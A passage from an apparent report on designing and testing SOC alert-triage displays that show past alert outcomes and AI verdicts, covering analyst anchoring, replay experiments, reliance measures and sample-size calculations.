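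Soroko and colleagues themselves warn that qualifications may bias readers and discourage them from judging a comment on its content. Evidence from breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram, suggests that people may defer to colleagues more than to software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. This may be partly because the AI's mistakes were easier to spot. A display could state how the colleague checked the alert, leave out their rank, and keep their name one click away for analysts who want to ask them a question.

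Soroko and colleagues suggest having analysts rate comments, partly to offset this bias. But the raters will often not know whether the old verdict was right, so a high rating may only mean that the comment was convincing. A button for reporting a wrong verdict, with a reason, would probably be more useful.

A designer can also deliberately include a similar alert that ended differently, to give the analyst a second explanation to test. The bird experiments offer some support for this, since experts resisted wrong suggestions better when the photographs contradicted the AI. However, showing one benign and one malicious alert could make the two outcomes look equally likely, so the display needs to explain why the second alert was picked and put the full count above both.

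### How much to show

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24 about explanations of AI-generated alerts in *Too Much to Trust?* (2025). During triage, the interviewees wanted a short summary, the main signs of an attack and a next step. They rarely mentioned using detailed charts of what had influenced the AI. One wanted to know which logs or past incidents a score was based on, such as 92% confidence that an email was phishing. Rastogi and colleagues recommend showing a brief explanation first, giving more detail on request, and adjusting the level of detail for junior and senior staff.

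This is good evidence of what SOC staff want, but weak evidence of what improves their decisions. The paper includes a curve showing trust rising and then falling as detail increases, but the curve is based on the researchers' coding of interview statements. The paper also reports that a display with adjustable detail cut average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes in a simulated SOC, but does not give the number of participants or the accuracy of their verdicts. Participants were also willing to accept explanations that seemed relevant and well supported even when the AI was less accurate. A short alert history that looks relevant could mislead them in the same way.

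The value of extra detail also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three steps. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

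In a separate experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They got 48.5% right with only the AI's answer and 72.5% with an explanation written by a language model. The AI was right on 60% of the questions, and people who saw these explanations still corrected fewer than half of its mistakes. The explanations for the two tasks came from different models, so the task may not be the only reason the results differ.

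Written reasoning may have helped with the logic questions because people could check each step against the text. By that argument, "benign, user confirmed by phone that she was in Lisbon" is worth showing in a history display, since an analyst can check whether it applies to the new alert. The same argument counts against showing "similarity 0.87", which gives the analyst nothing to check. This is an inference from puzzles, and nobody seems to have tested it on alerts.

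Chowdhury and Tanvir studied how a triage display should present a model's confidence, but their results come entirely from simulation. Each simulated analyst followed a fixed rule, escalating above 50% with a plain display, above 70% with raw confidence scores, and above about 9% when the display took costs into account. With one model, raw scores increased missed attacks from 23,693 to 32,490, but only because the researchers assumed that people who see scores demand more certainty. They planned an experiment with 40 students and practitioners but left it for future work.

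Their uncertainty labels also illustrate a design mistake. They call an alert highly uncertain if its chance of being an attack is between 45% and 55%, but with a 9% threshold an analyst should escalate all of those alerts. Jane's login, which had a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being an attack before the mail forwarding, is exactly at their threshold, yet they would label it "low uncertainty". A display should mark an alert as a close call when its probability is near the escalation threshold.

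### Two displays for Jane's login

For the earlier record of 19 benign sign-ins and 1 malicious one, a poor display might read:

> **Similar alerts: 95% benign**
>
> **Recommended action: close**
>
> Last closed by: senior analyst

A better one has two steps. The first appears beside the alert:

> **Checks that settled similar sign-ins:** phone call to the user, travel calendar, new mail-forwarding rules
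>
> **Your provisional verdict:** close / escalate / unsure

The second appears once the analyst has answered:

> **20 similar sign-ins, 4 March to 28 August**
>
> 1 malicious, 4 benign and confirmed with the user, 15 closed without confirmation
>
> Matched on: detector, time of day, new country. Not matched on: mail forwarding.
>
> **Closest confirmed benign alert (12 June):** user on holiday, reached by phone. No forwarding rule.
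>
> **Similar alert that ended differently (9 May; chosen for contrast, not typical):** stolen password. Forwarding rule created four minutes after login.
>
> **Chance of an attack from this record alone:** about 9% if every verdict is right, higher if some closures were wrong. This SOC escalates above 2%.
>
> **Do these alerts change your verdict? Why?** (Open original records)

The list of checks comes first because it can help the analyst find the forwarding rule without suggesting a verdict. The provisional verdict records what the analyst thought before seeing any outcomes. The case for delaying the outcomes comes from experiments outside security, whereas the case for the other changes depends mostly on arithmetic and inference.

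The revised display replaces "95%" with a count because 95% could mean 19 of 20 or 1,900 of 2,000, and the larger sample would justify much more confidence. The count also separates confirmed verdicts from unconfirmed ones. The dates help the analyst consider whether the detection rules or Jane's working habits have changed since then.

"Close" disappears because it contradicts the SOC's threshold, even if all 20 verdicts are right. An analyst could still close the alert after reaching Jane by phone, but the reason would be the call rather than the 19 closures.

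The line about matching helps prevent double counting because it lets the analyst see that Jane's forwarding rule is new evidence. The two example alerts show why the rule matters, and the second is labelled so the analyst knows the software didn't pick it as typical. The display no longer includes the senior analyst's rank because rank doesn't show how anyone checked the alert.

The second step is probably longer than Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees would like. The count, the contrasting alert and the threshold should stay visible, but the matching details and the benign example could be hidden until the analyst clicks to see them. Hiding the matching details would make double counting more likely, though.

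### Routine alerts and costly ones

Asking for a provisional verdict on every alert would waste time and could do harm. Suppose the software recommends closing 1,000 alerts and is wrong about 10 of them. If analysts reacted to a forcing function as Buçinca and colleagues' participants did, it would prevent about 2 missed attacks and cause about 50 needless escalations. That is worthwhile if a missed attack does 50 times as much harm as a needless escalation, but not if it does 10 times as much. The participants were choosing meals, which is a poor guide to the exact numbers for security alerts, but the balance in any SOC will depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

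Letting analysts quickly reuse a past explanation may be right for an alert such as the scheduled security scan in Moosmann and colleagues' study, because the software can check that the explanation still applies. The software could show "Known scanner, scheduled for today, same source as last week" and offer a single button to close the alert. If the address or the schedule doesn't match, the button should disappear. The number of past closures hardly matters here, because the analyst is reusing a reason that the software has verified.

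The alert about Jane's login needs the slower display because an intruder with her password could read a sensitive database. So do alerts about administrator accounts, backups and other systems where one missed attack could do serious damage, even if nearly all such alerts are harmless.

Professionals may already take more care over cases they recognise as serious. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were more likely to report non-critical findings when they saw the AI's flag immediately (76% against 65%), but the timing made little difference for critical findings (67% against 65%). This suggests that anchoring is a bigger danger when a case looks unimportant, and intruders would want their alerts to look that way.

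The SOC should therefore choose the display based on what the account or machine can reach, not on how similar alerts were resolved. Otherwise, a run of mistaken benign verdicts would move a dangerous type of alert into the display meant for quick handling, where analysts would be least likely to notice the mistake.

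## Testing a display of past alerts before and after it goes live

Nobody has tested the two-step display for Jane Doe's login, so a SOC should try it on its own analysts before relying on it. It can do this with a replay experiment, in which analysts judge closed alerts as if they were new and researchers compare their verdicts with the true answers.

The best model for such a test is Microsoft's trial of its own phishing tool, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Experts re-examined 93 emails that employees had reported and found that 11 were malicious. The AI had judged all 93 correctly, so the researchers had to invent mistakes. For example, they labelled a fake Microsoft 365 message "not malicious" and added an explanation taken from a genuine message, after checking that no details obviously clashed.

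Each analyst's queue included one malicious email chosen to receive a wrong AI verdict. Of the analysts who saw that verdict, 46% (about 26 of 56) missed the email, compared with 17% (about 9 of 52) of those working without the AI. With so few judgements, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

### Four versions of the same alert

Some of the old verdicts may be wrong, so the test can't use them as the correct answers. Two experienced reviewers should investigate each closed alert again without seeing its recorded outcome, using any evidence that has emerged since. If they can't reach a verdict on an alert, the researchers have to leave it out, which makes the test somewhat easier than real triage. A SOC with too few real attacks can add staged ones.

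The researchers then prepare four versions of each alert:

| Condition | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| No history | The new alert and the usual tools |
| Facts only | The same, plus similar past alerts without their outcomes |
| Correct outcomes | The same past alerts with correct outcomes |
| Misleading precedent | The same past alerts, but the closest one has a wrong outcome |

Suppose Jane's login was an attack, and the closest past alert is the earlier attack on Omar's account. The facts-only version shows Omar's unfamiliar login and the mail forwarding. The next version adds "malicious, password stolen". The misleading version replaces this with "benign, user on holiday", which a hurried analyst might well write. Because the last three conditions show the same past alerts, any difference between their results should come from the attached outcomes and notes.

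A correct verdict can also mislead an analyst, for instance if Omar really was on holiday but Jane isn't. Testing this requires a past alert with different facts, so researchers should analyse those cases separately.

In the misleading condition, most of the harmless alerts should keep their correct outcomes. Otherwise, analysts may notice that the record is unreliable and stop using it. The result will show how much harm a misleading precedent does when one appears. If such a precedent raises the rate of missed attacks by 10 percentage points, but only 1 attack in 20 has one, the overall rate rises by 0.5 points, and correct precedents may more than offset this.

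A computer should randomly assign each analyst to one condition, with similar numbers of junior and senior analysts in each, and shuffle the order of the alerts. Analysts shouldn't judge alerts they originally closed. Letting analysts choose whether to use the display would spoil the comparison. Banstola and colleagues introduced their AI companion in stages, first using it in their own triage and then offering it to experienced analysts after a briefing on its limits. This is a careful way to introduce a tool, but if analysts who use it perform differently from those who don't, the reason may be that the two groups already differed.

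The test needs to run on a copy of the triage software that can't close live alerts, block accounts or add verdicts to the real record. A planted "benign" verdict on a live alert could let an intruder stay in the network, and a later search might retrieve that verdict as a genuine precedent. Analysts also need time away from the live queue, or real alerts will wait while they judge old ones.

Before the test, researchers should tell analysts that some records may be wrong, without saying which. Once everyone has finished, they should show each analyst the planted outcomes, the right answers and the evidence for them. Without this debriefing, an analyst could go back to work believing that Omar was on holiday. Managers shouldn't see individual scores, since analysts who fear for their jobs will be unusually careful.

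Excluding participants for low scores could hide the harm done by misleading past alerts, which can themselves cause low scores. The phishing trial excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* used a safer check, two alerts that told participants which answer to select. It also cites a 2018 experiment in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer. A replay test needs a much higher proportion of attacks than a real queue has, so it will probably underestimate how often analysts miss attacks at work.

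### Reliance on a recorded outcome

If an analyst closes Jane's alert after seeing a benign precedent, researchers can't tell whether the precedent changed the analyst's mind. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for a decision before and after the advice, and count only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ. They use two measures:

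relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected by following the AI ÷ all wrong first decisions where the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept against the AI's advice ÷ all right first decisions where the AI was wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used relative AI reliance.

To adapt the measures to a history display, replace the AI's advice with the recorded outcome of the closest past alert. The outcome counts as right if it matches the true answer for the new alert. Here are 200 invented decisions, pooled from the conditions with correct and misleading outcomes:

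| First verdict | Recorded outcome | Final verdict right | Final verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 18 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 28 | 12 |
| Right | Right | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 30 |

Relative reliance on the record is 18 ÷ 30, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 28 ÷ 40, or 70%. The other 130 decisions don't count towards either measure because the record matched what the analyst already thought.

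Accuracy rises from 70% to 73% in this example, but the display may still do more harm than good. Suppose 4 of the 18 verdicts that analysts corrected were about attacks, and 9 of the 12 right verdicts that they abandoned were too. The display then causes five more missed attacks and prevents 11 needless escalations. The result is a net harm if a missed attack is more than 2.2 times as harmful as a needless escalation.

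Asking for a first verdict may make analysts more careful. If the finished display won't ask for a first verdict, the researchers should also test a group that sees everything at once, and compare only its final verdicts with those of the other groups. Analysts in the no-history and facts-only conditions should also get a second chance to answer, because people sometimes change their minds without new information. The researchers should count analysts who first answer "unsure" separately, since they have no first verdict to keep or abandon.

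It is important to report how well analysts tell right advice from wrong, as well as an overall score for appropriate reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When the AI was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

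### Errors, effort and trust

The main results should be the share of attacks that analysts close and the share of harmless alerts that they escalate. The researchers should also record how long each alert takes, what evidence the analyst opens and how confident the analyst is.

Confidence ratings are most useful when researchers look at wrong verdicts separately. If a misleading past alert raises analysts' confidence in wrong verdicts from 3 to 4 out of 5, they are less likely to ask a colleague for help. An average over all verdicts could hide that rise.

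*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people read by putting each document in a box that participants had to click to open. The 208 participants judged an AI's fact-checks. Of those who saw no written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that each saw a different kind of explanation. The groups with explanations didn't follow wrong advice significantly more often, so opening less evidence doesn't always lead to worse decisions. A replay test should therefore also record whether the analyst opened the evidence that settles the case, such as Jane's mail settings.

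A trust questionnaire can't replace any of these measures. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a borderline result. Average trust barely changed, at 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so researchers who measured only trust would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

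Warren and colleagues report that people who trusted the AI more also followed it more, with a correlation of 0.425. If that figure is right, trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. I wouldn't put much weight on it, because the paper also reports negative correlations within all three groups. The groups trusted and followed the AI to similar degrees, so those negative correlations are hard to reconcile with a positive correlation overall.

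Asking analysts separately how much they trust the detector and the record could still help explain a result. For example, low trust in the record could explain why analysts ignored correct precedents.

### How many alerts and analysts

Suppose analysts miss 10% of attacks without history, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 20% with misleading precedents. They want an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives

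(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196 malicious alerts per condition

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

This assumes that every judgement is independent, but a careless analyst will tend to miss several attacks. The correction for this is called the design effect. If each analyst judges 20 attacks and the correlation between one analyst's judgements is 0.05, then

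design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

The test now needs 196 × 1.95, or about 383, judgements of malicious alerts per condition. That takes 20 analysts per condition, or 80 for all four. If a fifth of the alerts are malicious, each analyst has to judge 100 alerts, which would take over eight hours at five minutes per alert.

Even this requirement may be too low. In the false-alarm experiment, participants' detection rates ranged from under a third of attacks to all of them. The spread in the group that saw 25 attacks each implies a correlation of roughly 0.17, which would more than double the requirement to 42 analysts per condition. Most of those participants were not working analysts. Working analysts may differ less from one another, so the researchers should run a small pilot to find out.

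Few SOCs can spare 80 analysts. Those that can't could test only the no-history and misleading conditions, or run the test jointly with other SOCs. SOCs could also recruit more analysts and give each of them fewer alerts. With 10 attacks each and a correlation of 0.05, the test needs 29 analysts per condition but only about 285 judgements of attacks.

A small test that finds no significant harm doesn't show that the display is safe. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take over 3,800 malicious alerts per condition, even before the correction for differences between analysts. The researchers should therefore report the range of effects that fit their data. They should also draw the alerts from a large pool, because 80 people judging the same 20 attacks reveal little about how analysts would handle other attacks.

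### What changes with repeated use

An analyst may read past alerts carefully in the first week but only glance at them by the eighth. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, about half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed this kind of change.

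They recommend measuring four effects. Suppose researchers test analysts in week 8 and get these invented results:

| Analysts' experience of the display | Missed attacks |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 10% |
| Got it for the first time this week | 7% |
| Have had it since week 1 | 13% |
| Had it until last week, then lost it | 14% |

The immediate effect is the change when analysts first get the display, here a drop of 3 percentage points in the share of attacks missed. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, here a rise of 6 points. The global effect is the sum of the two, a rise of 3 points compared with never having the display. This display would probably have passed a one-day test.

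The skilling effect is the difference between analysts who have just lost the display and those who never had it. The 4-point rise here suggests that analysts have become worse at investigating on their own, which matters when the history search stops working.

Measuring all four effects requires what Wang and Baiocchi call a stepped double wedge design. Researchers randomly assign some analysts to have the display throughout and others never to have it. The rest gain or lose it at different times. Before launch, a SOC could do this with weekly replay sessions, and it could later stagger the real launch in the same way, but without planted precedents.

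A simpler method is to show the history on a random half of each analyst's alerts, but this can mismeasure the display's effect. Suppose constant use of the display would gradually make analysts 20 percentage points more likely to follow the record. Analysts who see it half the time might become only 10 points more likely to do so. The test would then miss half of the increase in over-reliance when a precedent is wrong. If 90% of precedents are right, it would also underestimate the display's effect on overall accuracy by 8 points, according to Wang and Baiocchi's formula.

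The double wedge avoids this bias but needs many people. In a simulation with a habit of that size, it had a smaller total error than the simpler method only with about 175 or more decision-makers. With a habit half as strong, it needed about 833. A single SOC would do better to give the display to only half its analysts and test both groups several times. This would show whether the global effect changes, but it can't separate the immediate effect from habituation.

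Analysts also influence each other. Those with the display may close alerts too quickly, and their verdicts then enter the shared record. They may also pass on shortcuts to colleagues without the display. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites or groups in such cases. A SOC could assign teams that serve different customers and keep their records separate, but it would then need even more analysts.

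### Signs of trouble after launch

A SOC should start logging closing times, the evidence analysts open and the past alerts on their screens several weeks before launch, to have a baseline. It also needs reviewers to reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the history. That sample alone won't catch many missed attacks. If 1 in 1,000 closed alerts is a missed attack, a review of 200 has an 82% chance of finding none. Repeating the replay test every few months would provide more cases with known answers.

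Analysts may close alerts faster and open less evidence after the display goes live. Anchoring could be the cause, but the display may also show a fact they used to search for, or the new alerts may be easier. Practice also makes people faster. It seems to have done so during the false-alarm experiment, although tiredness could also explain that result. The change is more worrying if analysts stop opening the evidence that would distinguish an attack from an employee being on holiday.

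Verdicts may also increasingly match the first precedent on the list, but a good search tool or a queue of almost entirely harmless alerts would produce the same pattern. To test whether the order influences analysts, the software can randomly choose which of several equally similar past alerts to put first. If verdicts tend to change with the outcome listed first, the order is influencing analysts. This check is safe on live alerts as long as every outcome shown is genuine and the full count stays visible.

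Runs of identical errors suggest that analysts are copying a bad record, although analysts who never saw each other's verdicts can also make the same mistake if they all follow an outdated procedure or trust the same reputation service. The display is the likelier cause if the log shows that analysts who saw the wrong precedent made the error much more often than those who handled similar alerts without seeing it.

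The most direct warning sign is analysts overriding precedents less often when reviewers later find those precedents to be wrong, but this could have other explanations. Reviewers may have corrected the obvious mistakes, leaving only those that anyone would miss. Analysts' own first verdicts may also have become less accurate, giving them fewer reasons to disagree with the precedents. Relative self-reliance in the replay test helps separate these explanations, because the test uses alerts of known difficulty and the measure counts only cases where the analyst's first verdict was right.

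For alerts that could involve serious damage, the SOC shouldn't wait until it knows the cause before acting. It can hide the recorded outcomes for that type of alert, keep showing the facts, and have reviewers recheck recent closures.
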